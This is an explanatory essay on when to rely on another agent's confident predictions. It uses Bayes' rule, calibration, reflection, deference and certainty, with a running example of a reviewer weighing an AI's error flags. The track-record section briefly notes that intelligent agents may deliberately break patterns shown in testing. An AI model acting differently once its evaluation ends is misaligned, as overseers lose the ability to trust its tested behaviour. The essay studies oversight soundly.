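# When one agent can rely on another's confident but uncertain predictions, and what this means for AI oversight

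## What does it mean to rely on another agent's prediction?

To rely on another agent's prediction is to adopt its probability for a claim, or to act on that probability, without checking the claim oneself. The other agent can be a person, an institution or an AI system. A pilot who plans a route around a weather forecast relies on a prediction in this sense, as does a patient who accepts a diagnosis. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have a fairly exact way of asking when this is reasonable. They consider an agent who learns how probable another agent thinks a claim is and must decide how to respond.

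Suppose a reviewer must approve a technical document before it goes out. She has read it and it seemed sound to her, but an AI system that processed the same document reports that it is 99% sure there is a serious error. She could respond in three ways that are easy to confuse.

### Believing, acting and handing over

She could adopt the AI's opinion as her own and be 99% confident in the claim. She would then be very surprised to learn that the document was fine.

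She could also act as if the document had an error without being nearly that sure. Suppose sending it back takes one day, while letting a serious error through leads to fifty days of repairs. Sending it back is then worthwhile if she thinks the chance of an error is above 2%, so she can return the document even if she thinks the AI's 99% is badly inflated. She could also believe the AI and still not have enough reason to act. If her only option is to cancel the author's contract, and a wrongful cancellation would be 200 times as bad as a missed error, she needs to be more than 99.5% sure, so fully accepting the AI's 99% would not be enough. The philosopher Richard Holton makes a similar point about reliance in general, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. He says that a person who relies on something happening only has to plan on it, and may have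 doubts while doing so.

Or she could let the AI approve or return documents itself. She then commits to its decisions before seeing any of its predictions, including decisions she would have overruled. Some philosophers tie belief closely to this kind of delegation. *Deference Done Better* (2021) defines deferring to someone as preferring to use their opinions over one's own for any decision.

### Credence, evidence and possible worlds

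The probability an agent gives to a claim is its credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, one traditional way to make sense of such a number is through betting: someone with credence 0.99 in an error should accept a price of $99 for a bet that pays $100 if there is one. (The link is rough, since some people hate betting.)

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. Imagine 10,000 documents of the kind that reach the reviewer, 2,000 of them with a serious error, so that the chance of an error is 20% before anyone looks. The AI compares the figures in each document with their sources. In 1,000 documents the figures clash, and 990 of those contain a serious error. The probability of an error given a clash is therefore 990/1,000, or 99%. In symbols, with H for the error and E for the clash:

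P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Learning of the clash means striking out the 9,000 documents without one, and scaling up what remains until the probabilities again sum to 1.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that separates the starting point from the evidence. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

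The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Figures clash in 49.5% of the documents with an error (990 of 2,000) and in 0.125% of those without one (10 of 8,000), so the factor is 396. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 396 gives odds of 99 to 1, or a 99% probability that a document with clashing figures has an error.

It therefore takes strong evidence to move someone from 20% to 99%, and weaker evidence can be mistaken for it. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) describes a screening test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. If 0.5% of the population has the disease, a positive result multiplies the odds by about 50 but still leaves them at only 1 to 4. The test's 99% is the chance of a positive result given the disease, whereas the AI's 99% is supposed to be the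 chance of an error given everything the AI has found, and to already account for how likely an error was to begin with.

The reviewer has evidence too. She noticed how the text reads, though she did not compare any figures. Economists represent private information like hers as a partition, a division of all the possible worlds, or states, into cells. An agent can tell which cell the actual world is in, but not which world in that cell it is. *Notes on Common Knowledge* (Rasmusen, 2009) gives an example with seven possible states and a player whose cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6,7}. If the true state is 1, the player learns only that it is 1 or 2.

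We can treat the 10,000 documents as the possible worlds, since the one on the reviewer's desk could be any of them. The AI's two cells are "figures clash" and "figures agree", and the reviewer's are "reads smoothly" and "reads oddly". The table shows how many documents in each combination have a serious error, using made-up numbers.

| | Figures clash | Figures agree | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads smoothly | 152 of 160 (95%) | 648 of 7,840 (8%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) |
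| Reads oddly | 838 of 840 (99.8%) | 362 of 1,160 (31%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |
| All | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 1,010 of 9,000 (11%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) |

If both agents start by treating all 10,000 worlds as equally likely, they have a common prior, meaning the same probability distribution before either gets any private information. Suppose the document reads smoothly but its figures are inconsistent. The reviewer, going by her reading alone, puts the probability of an error at 10%. The AI puts it at 99%. Their estimates are very far apart even though neither has made a mistake.

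### The AI's credence as something to learn

Before the report arrives, the reviewer does not know how confident the AI will be, but she can have a credence about that too. Of the 8,000 documents that read smoothly, 160 have clashing figures, so her credence that the AI will report 99% should be 2%. The AI's confidence is a fact about the world that she can be unsure of and then learn, like a thermometer reading she has not yet seen.

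Only a clash brings the AI to 99%, so once she learns that it is at 99%, she can infer that the figures in the document clash without looking at them. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced on Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". The summary loses nothing in this simple example, but in most real cases many different bodies of evidence could have produced the same 99%, and nobody could work out which one did from the number alone.

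The reviewer sees only a report, which can differ from the agent's actual credence because people round, boast and lie. With a language model, it is not even obvious what the number represents. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model's stated confidence is simply more generated text, since training teaches a model how people express confidence, which is different from teaching it how often they are right.

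The reviewer does not have to settle whether the system really has credences, however, because she can apply Bayes' rule to the report itself. For that, she needs to know how much more often this system reports "99%" for documents with an error than for sound ones.

An agent's past reports can supply part of the answer. An agent is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability x, a fraction x turn out to be true. The AI in the table is calibrated at 99%, since 990 of its 1,000 reports at that level are right. A less well calibrated system might report 99% for 1,360 of the 10,000 documents, of which only 1,200 have an error, so these reports would be right 88% of the time. Each would have a Bayes factor of 30, because the system gives 99% to 60% of faulty documents and 2% of sound ones. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 30 gives 7.5 to 1, which is also 88%. Such a report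 is still good evidence of an error, but it supports a probability of 88% rather than the reported 99%.

A system can also be well calibrated without being useful. One that reported the 20% base rate for every document would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell the documents apart. Still, a calibrated system that knows nothing can score better than a knowledgeable one that is miscalibrated. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 AI models 200 four-option questions and scored their stated probabilities with a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Five of the models scored worse than a guesser who picks at random and always reports 25% would on average.

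### From "it is 99% sure" to "I should be 99% sure"

If the reviewer simply moved her own credence to 99% on hearing the report, she would be following a rule philosophers call reflection. This can be the wrong response if the two agents have different information or different priors, or if the AI's reasoning is faulty or self-interested.

A reviewer who has information the AI lacks should not simply adopt its prediction, even when the AI is honest and calibrated. In the table, a document that has clashing figures but reads smoothly has a 95% chance of containing an error. The AI's 99% is correct given its information, but the reviewer also knows that the text reads smoothly, so for her the chance that the document is sound is 5% rather than 1%. If the text had read oddly, she should have put the chance of an error above 99%. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) gives a more drastic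 case. A forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that her listener has been seeding the clouds. Instead of adopting the 5%, the listener should ask what her probability would be if she knew about the seeding. The reviewer would be in a similar position if the document's author had phoned her that morning and explained why the figures differ.

Different priors are harder to deal with, because two agents can share all their evidence, obey every rule of probability, and still disagree. Suppose the AI starts from even odds and finds evidence with a Bayes factor of 99, which brings it to 99%. A reviewer who accepts the same factor but starts from 20% arrives at 96%, and one who starts from 1 in 1,000 arrives at only 9%. If the second reviewer's prior is low because she has spent years reviewing such documents, she and the AI have different information, and telling the AI about those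 years could remove the disagreement. Priors differ in the strict sense only when the two agents would still disagree after pooling all their evidence.

Bayesians dispute whether reasonable agents can disagree in that way. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the probability rules, while objective Bayesians add constraints, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to favour one possibility. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2014) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's view that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". This seems at first to conflict with experience, since scientists with similar training can debate a theory for decades and still give it different probabilities without anyone seeming irrational. The conflict is sharper because Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that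 two agents with the same prior must have equal credences once those credences are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

How far we can rely on a prediction also depends on how well the predictor reasons. Elga imagines a forecaster who has excellent weather data but is very drunk, so her 99% confidence is worth little. AI systems can also reason poorly about their predictions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked an AI model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open problems in mathematics, and then had it try. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the problems. The estimates carried some information, since the problems it resolved tended to have received higher estimates than the rest, but anyone who took them at face value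 would have been badly misled.

Stated confidence alone also doesn't show how accurate a system is, because the same stated confidence can mean different things from different systems. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro reported nearly identical average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but the OpenAI model was right 97.1% of the time and the Google model 84.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the OpenAI model's accuracy while reporting an average confidence of only 89.3%.

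Self-interest can distort an agent's predictions even when the agent is competent, and training in probability does not fix this. A consultant who earns a fee for every error found may know that a document is probably fine and still report a 99% chance that it contains an error. Philosophers who write about trust therefore require both competence and willingness in the person trusted. A calibrated record on past documents is evidence of both, but the consultant chose what to report each time, and a larger fee could change that choice on the next document.

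### When the AI knows more than its overseer

For many documents, the reviewer can fill these gaps herself. She can ask which figures conflict, look them up, and form her own view. She is then no longer relying on the AI. This gets harder as the AI's knowledge outgrows hers. She may be unable to tell which of her own observations it has already taken into account, or whether a strange step in its argument is a mistake or reflects something she has not learned.

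Laypeople have always faced a version of this problem with human experts. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists the kinds of evidence a layperson can use without sharing the expertise: the arguments rival experts give, how many other experts agree, and the experts' credentials, interests, biases and track records. A track record looks like the most promising of these for AI, since an overseer can test a system on thousands of documents whose errors she already knows. But it supports a prediction about the next document only if the system goes on behaving as it did in the tests. That is a safer assumption for a thermometer than for an intelligent agent. Demski points out in *Abram Demski*, a project page from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, that intelligent agents can break patterns that were otherwise robust, and often do so deliberately.

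The reviewer also takes a risk if she refuses to rely on anything she cannot check. Of the 10,000 documents, 160 read smoothly but have clashing figures. If she trusts her own reading and approves all 160, she lets through 152 serious errors. If she relies on the AI's prediction and returns them all, she delays 8 sound documents.

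## How sure should I become on learning that another agent is 99% sure?

In the simplest case, the reviewer has not yet opened the document. If she and the AI started from the same prior, and the AI has updated correctly on true evidence, then she should become exactly 99% sure there is an error when she learns that the AI is 99% sure. This follows from the rules of probability alone.

### Why a common prior makes 99% the right answer

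Suppose the AI can now tell apart two kinds of clash in the same 10,000 documents: totals that do not add up, and figures that differ from their source.

| What the AI finds | Documents | With a serious error | The AI's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals do not add up | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| A figure differs from its source | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Figures agree | 9,000 | 1,010 | 11% |

The reviewer learns only that the AI is 99% sure, so she cannot tell which kind of clash it found. She doesn't need to know this to become 99% sure herself, because the AI's report leaves her with 1,000 possible documents, of which 990 have an error.

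The general argument has the same shape. Let H be the claim that there is an error, and let B stand for any of the AI's possible findings, exactly one of which occurs in each possible world. Since both agents start from the same prior P, the AI's credence after finding B is P(H | B). Learning that its credence is x tells the reviewer that it made one of the findings for which P(H | B) = x. Summing over those findings gives

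P(H | the AI's credence is x) = Σ P(H | B) P(B) / Σ P(B) = x Σ P(B) / Σ P(B) = x

This is the rule called reflection.

### Reflection and one's future self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed reflection in 1984 as a rule about one person at two times. If I learn that tomorrow I will be 99% sure of something, I should be 99% sure of it today. We don't need to assume a common prior separately here, because my future self starts from my present credences.

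His original argument was about betting. Suppose someone is 50% sure of an error today but certain that she will be 99% sure tomorrow. Today she would sell a bet for $50 that pays $100 if there is an error. Tomorrow she would buy it back for $99, losing $49 either way.

Later, van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, dropped the betting argument and defended a more general rule, that a present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one might come to hold. In his example, a weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m., although his own procedures guarantee that his 8 a.m. update will be below 20%. The evening forecast is flawed regardless of any bets on it. In the documents example, the prior of 20% satisfies the rule because it lies between the AI's two possible later opinions, 99% and about 11%. The AI has a 10% chance of reaching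 the first and a 90% chance of reaching the second, which averages to the prior.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses several well-known counterexamples to reflection. In one, due to David Christensen, a drug makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows that she is about to take it should not become 99% sure that she can fly. In another, due to William Talbott, someone eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget the meal and give it a probability of only 10%, since she eats spaghetti one evening in ten. She should not lower her probability to 10% now, while she is eating it.

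In both cases one of the assumptions in the derivation fails. Briggs proves that reflection holds for someone who is certain that she will update by conditioning and that what she learns will be true, given some idealizations such as perfect knowledge of her own credences. Experts who doubt their own expertise raise further problems. The drug violates one of these conditions, and so does forgetting, because forgetting is not conditioning on evidence. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) makes the same point about memory with the example of a person who sees a coin land heads and knows that she will have forgotten it in a year. She should not go back to 50% now. The drug-taker's bets do guarantee her a loss, but on Briggs's account this shows only that she has reason to distrust her future self, not that her present beliefs are inconsistent.

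Another agent can also reason badly, like the person on the drug, or lack information that the listener has, like the forgetful diner.

To correct for bad reasoning, Briggs says that on learning that the credence is x, one should move to x − D, where D is the average amount by which x overshoots what the evidence supports. Suppose that one in ten of the AI's 99% reports comes from a software fault that has nothing to do with the document. Those reports leave the chance of an error at 20%, so D is a tenth of 79 points, and the reviewer should be about 91% sure of an error. Even if the fault caused only one of these reports in a hundred, the chance that the document is sound would rise from 1% to 1.8%, so at this level of confidence a small chance of malfunction can matter about as much as all the doubt the AI has expressed.

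### When the listener has evidence of her own

Missing information is the more common problem, since two agents rarely know all the same things. Call the reviewer's own evidence F. Once she has both F and a report of x, Bayes' rule gives

odds of an error = x / (1 − x) × P(F | H and the report) / P(F | not-H and the report)

A report of 99% gives odds of 99 to 1, which she then adjusts for F. If, among the documents that get this report, F is equally likely with or without an error, the last factor is 1 and she stays at 99%. In that case the report screens off F, meaning that once she knows the AI's credence, F gives no further evidence about the error.

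Suppose instead that an outside auditor has passed the document. This auditor passes half of all sound documents and 1% of faulty ones, so a sound document is 50 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. Suppose too that the AI did not know about the audit, and that the audit and the AI's report are independent given the truth. This means that among sound documents, and separately among faulty ones, a pass is equally likely whether or not the AI reports 99%.

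Of every 10,000 documents that the AI puts at 99%, 9,900 have an error, and the auditor passes 99 of these. The auditor also passes 50 of the 100 sound ones. That makes 149 documents with both a 99% report and a pass, of which 99 are faulty. The odds have fallen from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and the reviewer should be 66% sure. (If the report had been exactly 100%, there would have been no sound documents for the auditor to pass.)

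If the AI had already taken the audit into account, she should stay at 99%. The AI's other evidence must have given odds of 4,950 to 1, and dividing by 50 for the audit left 99 to 1. Dividing by 50 again would count the audit twice.

The AI reports 99% whether or not it has seen the audit, so the reviewer has to know something about what it has seen. She can still give an answer if she is unsure. For example, if she has heard both the report and the audit result and thinks it equally likely that the AI had or had not seen the audit, she should average 66% and 99%, which gives about 83%.

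It is also easy to assume independence when it doesn't hold. In the previous section's table, a smooth read is 2.25 times as common among sound documents as among faulty ones. If the smooth read were independent of the AI's finding, it would lower 99% only to 98%. The table gives 95%, because among documents with clashing figures a smooth read is 5.2 times as common in the sound ones. The reviewer needs to know how well her evidence separates sound documents from faulty ones among those that get the same report from the AI, and she may have seen very few such documents.

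### Two reports can support more confidence than either

The listener should sometimes end up more confident than anyone she has heard from. Suppose the prior is 50%, and two AI systems each report 90% after examining different evidence, where the two sets of evidence are independent given the truth. Each report multiplies the odds by 9, so the two reports raise the odds from even to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If both systems reached 90% from the same evidence, the second report adds nothing and the listener should be 90% sure.

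Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call the upward effect synergy. In an example they borrow from Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage, and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% sure of the same dosage. The colleague's answer is a successful check on the doctor's own, so she should become more than 97% sure, whereas averaging the two figures would lower her confidence to 96.5%.

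When the agents share a prior, the formula for two independent reports is

combined odds = odds in report 1 × odds in report 2 / prior odds

We divide by the prior odds because each report already includes the prior, so multiplying the reports' odds alone would count it more than once. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with three friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach. Each is 80% sure of sun on Saturday, only because it is sunny there on 80% of days. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%, even though none of them has looked at a forecast. Dividing by the prior odds once for each friend after the first brings the answer back to 80%.

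With a low prior, the correction works the other way. If the prior is 20%, two independent reports of 90% together support 99.7%, because each system needed stronger evidence to reach 90%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) discusses a similar result for opinions about objective chances, where multiplying the odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

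Most real sources are only partly independent. If five advisers are together worth about three independent ones, Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising the odds in each report to the power 3/5 before multiplying them together. Starting from even odds, five reports of 90% then give 729 to 1, compared with 59,049 to 1 if the reports were treated as independent and 9 to 1 if they were treated as copies of one another. For five runs of the same AI system on the same document, the result depends almost entirely on the exponent, and there is no general method for choosing it.

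### When the priors differ

Without a common prior, the derivation of reflection is no longer valid. The listener can still treat the report as data and apply Bayes' rule, as with the less well calibrated system in the previous section. She only needs to know how likely the report would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

This calculation doesn't use the reported number directly. If a system reports being 99% sure of a fault for 90% of faulty documents and 45% of sound ones, the report only doubles the odds that a document is faulty, which raises a reviewer's probability from 20% to 33%. In the common-prior case, this method gives the same answer as reflection.

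Sometimes the listener knows roughly how the other agent's starting point differs from hers. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a basketball fan who is too optimistic about his team. If he would say 60% with no real evidence either way, hearing "60%" from him should not change her confidence, and hearing "90%" should multiply her odds by 6 rather than 9. They also allow for anti-experts, such as certain political pundits, whose confidence in a claim is a reason to doubt it.

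But people often have no idea what these likelihoods are. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university has never thought about how confident that professor would be if a given claim were false. The calculation also grows quickly. With two claims and two advisers who round their credences to the nearest 10%, a listener would have to spread her own credence over more than 300,000 possibilities. Easwaran and colleagues therefore offer multiplying the odds as a shortcut, but still regard full conditioning as the standard it approximates.

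### Should an authority's view replace one's own reasons?

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, think that a layperson facing a real authority should not do this kind of weighing at all. They defend preemption, the view that the authority's judgment replaces the layperson's own reasons for and against the claim. The rival total evidence view is that the judgment is one more reason, perhaps a very weighty one, to add to those she already has.

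The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose the AI is right about 99% of documents and the reviewer about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about roughly a fifth of the documents, and the AI will be right in 96% of those disagreements. If she sometimes sides with herself merely because her own view still seems right to her, she will make more mistakes than if she always followed the AI.

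This is a good argument against overruling the AI on a feeling, but it is much weaker when she can identify the cases where she knows something the AI does not. If the audit the AI had not seen favoured "no error" by 500 to 1 instead of 50 to 1, the chance of an error would be 17%. A reviewer who ignored the audit because the AI is usually better would be wrong in about five out of six such cases. So preemption seems correct for evidence the AI has already used, and the total evidence view seems correct for other evidence.

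Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI systems. People who see a system's impressive record may assume that it has already considered their reasons. They also get fewer warning signs, such as hesitation, than they would from a human expert. And if an opaque system returns only a verdict, a doctor who defers to it gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. This last point fits an image classifier better than a language model, which can offer reasons, though they may not be what produced its answer.

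Lange proposes that a user defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable than she is. The user should hold back or reconsider if the claim lies outside the area where the system was validated, if the system shows signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons the system plausibly did not take into account. Although Lange presents this as a total evidence view, it works much like preemption with exceptions, since a user who finds none of these problems defers. It also doesn't specify how much a user who does find a problem should adjust her confidence, whereas the odds calculation does if the numbers are available. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the standard for default deference.

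Others dispute whether AI systems can be authorities at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy amounts to genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on a system's predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert, though they are replying to a different critic of the comparison with human experts. A listener who treats reports as data doesn't need to settle this question, because she only needs to know how the reports correlate with the truth.

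She may want more than accuracy, however. In a follow-up on conversational AI in psychotherapy, Lange (2026) objects that clients who replace their own reasons with a chatbot's judgment undermine the self-knowledge and critical reflection that therapy aims to develop.

Lange suggests that the reviewer with the audit tell the AI about it and ask for an updated assessment. If the AI's credence falls from 99% to about 66%, it probably had not counted the audit. If it stays at 99%, the AI may have already counted the audit or may be failing to take it into account, and she will have to ask what it had seen.

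## What does exact certainty guarantee that 99% does not?

In the previous section, an audit that the AI had not seen lowered the reviewer's confidence in an error from 99% to 66%. If the AI's report had made her exactly 100% sure, no audit result that she thought possible could have lowered her confidence. She could also have combined any number of such reports without becoming less sure. Even a credence of 99.9999% offers neither guarantee. But an agent that is exactly certain and wrong cannot correct itself by conditioning on new evidence, which is why many statisticians advise against exact certainty about anything in the world.

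### Why later evidence cannot lower a probability of 1

Let E be the claim that the document has an error, R the AI's report, and F anything the reviewer might learn afterwards. Suppose that P(E | R) = 1, so that once she has the report the chance of a sound document is 0. "The document is sound and F happens" is one way for the document to be sound, so its chance is 0 too. As long as F had some positive chance of happening,

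P(not-E | F and R) = P(not-E and F | R) / P(F | R) = 0 / P(F | R) = 0

and E keeps its probability of 1. It doesn't matter what F is. It could be a favourable audit, or evidence that only the reviewer has, so a report that makes E certain for her leaves the two agents nothing to disagree about.

The theorem is about her probability of E given the report R, which can be below 1 even when the AI reports "100%". If one in a million such reports is wrong, P(E | R) is 99.9999%.

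Now suppose the report leaves a small chance ε that the document is sound, so that P(E | R) = 1 − ε. The chance that it is sound and F happens can then be anything up to ε, which gives

P(not-E | F and R) ≤ ε / P(F | R)

The less likely F was, the more damage it can do. If F's probability was below ε, the right-hand side is above 1, so the formula puts no limit on the damage.

For example, suppose the AI sends the reviewer 1,000 error flags, each at 99%, and 10 of them are false. Her own firm opinion contradicts 20 of the flags. If all 10 false flags are among those 20, the flags are right half the time when she disagrees and always right in the other 980 cases. This is the worst case the formula allows, since 0.01 / 0.02 is 50%.

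The false flags could also all be among the other 980, and then she should give way every time. A 99% success rate over all the flags is compatible with both cases. The audit from the previous section falls between them. Up to 67% of the flagged documents that passed it could have been sound under the formula, and 34% were.

The table shows the highest possible chance that a flag is false after a contrary finding, depending on how often such findings occur among the flags.

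| Share of flags with a contrary finding | Flags at 99% | Flags at 99.9% | Flags at 99.9999% | Flags at exactly 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Increasing certainty from 99% to 99.9% or higher protects against rarer surprises, but only exact certainty protects against all of them. Relying on the AI also makes the most difference in the surprising cases. When the reviewer already suspects an error, the AI's flag hardly changes what she does. She relies on it most when she would otherwise have approved the document, and the overall success rate may be a poor guide to how reliable the flag is in those cases.

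The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has proposed a condition stronger than high probability but weaker than certainty. As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes it, a hypothesis is stable if its probability stays high after one learns anything consistent with it. Suppose "high" means above 50% and there are finitely many possible worlds. The most damaging information would rule out all but one of the worlds where the hypothesis is true and none of the worlds where it is false. For the hypothesis to stay above 50% even then, each world where it is true must be more probable than all the worlds where it is false combined.

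The flags fail this test. If the document on the reviewer's desk is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, each correctly flagged document has a probability of 0.1%, while the 10 falsely flagged ones have a combined probability of 1%. If the reviewer then learned that the document was either one of those 10 or one particular correctly flagged document, the flag would have a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The same 99% would pass easily if we distinguished only two possibilities, "error" and "no error". Whether a claim is stable therefore depends partly on how finely we divide the possibilities, which makes stability an awkward standard for deciding when to rely on someone.

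### Combining many claims

A reviewer often needs several claims to be true at once. If each of a hundred claims is exactly certain, it is also certain that all of them are true, because the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false, which is zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a general limit on how uncertain a conclusion can be, where a claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. In a logically valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is never more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some probability distribution makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to that sum.

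For a hundred claims at 99%, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. What actually happens depends on how the claims are related:

- If they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or 36.6%.
- If they can only fail together, for example because one software fault would make all of them false, the chance that all are true is still 99%.
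- If exactly one of them must be false, the chance is 0. Suppose the AI knows that 99 documents in a batch of 100 have an error, but has no idea which one is sound. It should be 99% sure of an error in each document and certain that they do not all have one.

The last case is a version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg made famous. Each ticket in a large lottery is almost certain to lose, yet one of them will win. Someone who accepts every claim that is at least 99% probable would accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, and would also accept that one will win.

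The reviewer can reasonably act on each of a hundred flags and still expect some of them to be wrong. If she wants to be 99% sure that all hundred are right, and doesn't know how they are related, she needs to be 99.99% sure of each one. Knowing that they are independent would hardly lower that figure.

Long chains of reasoning have the same problem. An argument with 50 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, has only a 61% chance of containing no mistake. Backup steps help. The encyclopedia gives the example of a conclusion that needs one premise with an uncertainty of 1/11 and either of two others with uncertainties of 2/11 each. Adding all three gives an upper bound of 5/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty. A refined theorem lowers the bound to 3/11 by giving the two interchangeable premises half weight, since they can make the conclusion fail only if both are false.

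### What happens when a certain agent is wrong?

Suppose two AI systems have examined a document that is in fact sound. One is 99.9999% sure that it has an error, and the other is exactly certain that it does. Both then see the results of a series of independent checks. Each result is ten times as likely for a sound document as for a faulty one, so it should divide the odds of an error by ten. The first system starts at odds of about a million to 1, reaches even odds after six checks, and after eight gives an error a probability of about 1%. The second system starts at infinite odds, which are still infinite after being divided by ten, so it remains certain no matter how many checks it sees.

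Becoming exactly certain is equally hard. Going from 20% to 99.9999% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 4 million, and no finite factor is enough to reach 100%. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes that an agent that does not start out infinitely certain of a fact will not become so after finitely many observations with finite probabilities. An agent that is exactly certain must therefore have started that way, or have seen something to which it gave zero probability if the claim were false.

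If the certain system meets something it had given probability 0, such as proof that the document is sound, it cannot update using the usual ratio formula for conditional probability, because that would mean dividing by zero. This limitation is one reason the philosopher Alan Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, rejects the formula as an analysis of conditional probability. Some theories avoid the division by treating conditional probabilities as basic. An agent built that way could recover from a false certainty, but only if it already had probabilities conditional on being wrong, and its credence of 1 does not supply them.

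In *The philosophy of statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) describes a stricter version of the standard rule that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Under this version, called Cromwell's rule, A has probability 1 given B only if A follows logically from B. The name comes from a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote in 1650, while trying to persuade the Church of Scotland to stop supporting Charles II, which asked its members to consider that they might be mistaken (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*). Lindley recommends leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even astronauts who came back with samples of the cheese could not change your mind (quoted in Statistics How To, *Cromwell's Rule*).

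Ordinary conditioning is in tension with the spirit of this rule. When the AI conditions on a clash between the figures, it becomes certain that they clash, even though it could have misread a digit. Lindley's wording permits this certainty, since any claim follows from itself. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a version of updating that does not require certainty about the evidence. If the AI is 99% sure that the figures clash, it averages the credences it would have with and without a clash, 99% and 11%, using weights of 99% and 1%, and gets 98.1%. Because it never became certain of the clash, it can still change its mind about it later.

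People also disagree about whether logic and mathematics should be exempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Infinite Certainty*, says he is not absolutely sure even that 2 + 2 = 4, since he could be hallucinating or misremembering all his evidence for it. Taken literally, this breaks the rules of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1. But those rules describe a reasoner who recognizes every logical truth without error. People and AI systems make mistakes in logic, so it makes sense for them to keep some doubt about whether they have recognized a logical truth correctly.

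### Why probability 1 is not the same as knowledge

A pointer spins and stops at a random point on a continuous dial numbered from 0 to 1. The chance that it stops in any particular tenth of the dial is 10%, and in any particular thousandth, 0.1%. The chance that it stops at exactly 0.5 is smaller than every positive number, so it is 0. Before looking, an observer should therefore give probability 1 to the claim that the pointer is not at exactly 0.5. But it could still be there, because it has to stop somewhere and every point has the same zero chance.

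The observer is certain of this claim (gives it probability 1) but does not know it. In the partition model from the first section, an agent knows a claim if it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. *Events Concerning Knowledge* (Green 2010) gives both definitions and a legal example of why the difference can matter. In Anglo-American courts, a witness can testify that she saw the defendant commit the crime, but not that she is subjectively certain he did it, unless her certainty comes from what she observed.

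The dial example also shows a limit of the earlier result about combining certainties. For each point on the dial, the observer is certain that the pointer is not there, but these claims cannot all be true because the pointer must be somewhere. Certainties combine without loss if they can be written in a list, even an endless one, but a continuous dial has too many points to list.

In the table of 10,000 documents, every document has a positive probability, so knowledge and exact certainty coincide. More generally, Halpern observes in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* that an agent can be certain of something false only in a set of worlds with total probability 0.

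This guarantee depends on whose probabilities we use. Suppose the developers of an AI system gave probability 0 to misprints in its reference tables. When a document disagrees with a table, the system is certain that the document is wrong. By its own probabilities, it will never be mistaken about this, but if the tables do contain misprints, it could be mistaken every week. Calling its certainty "knowledge" would hide the assumption that caused the mistakes.

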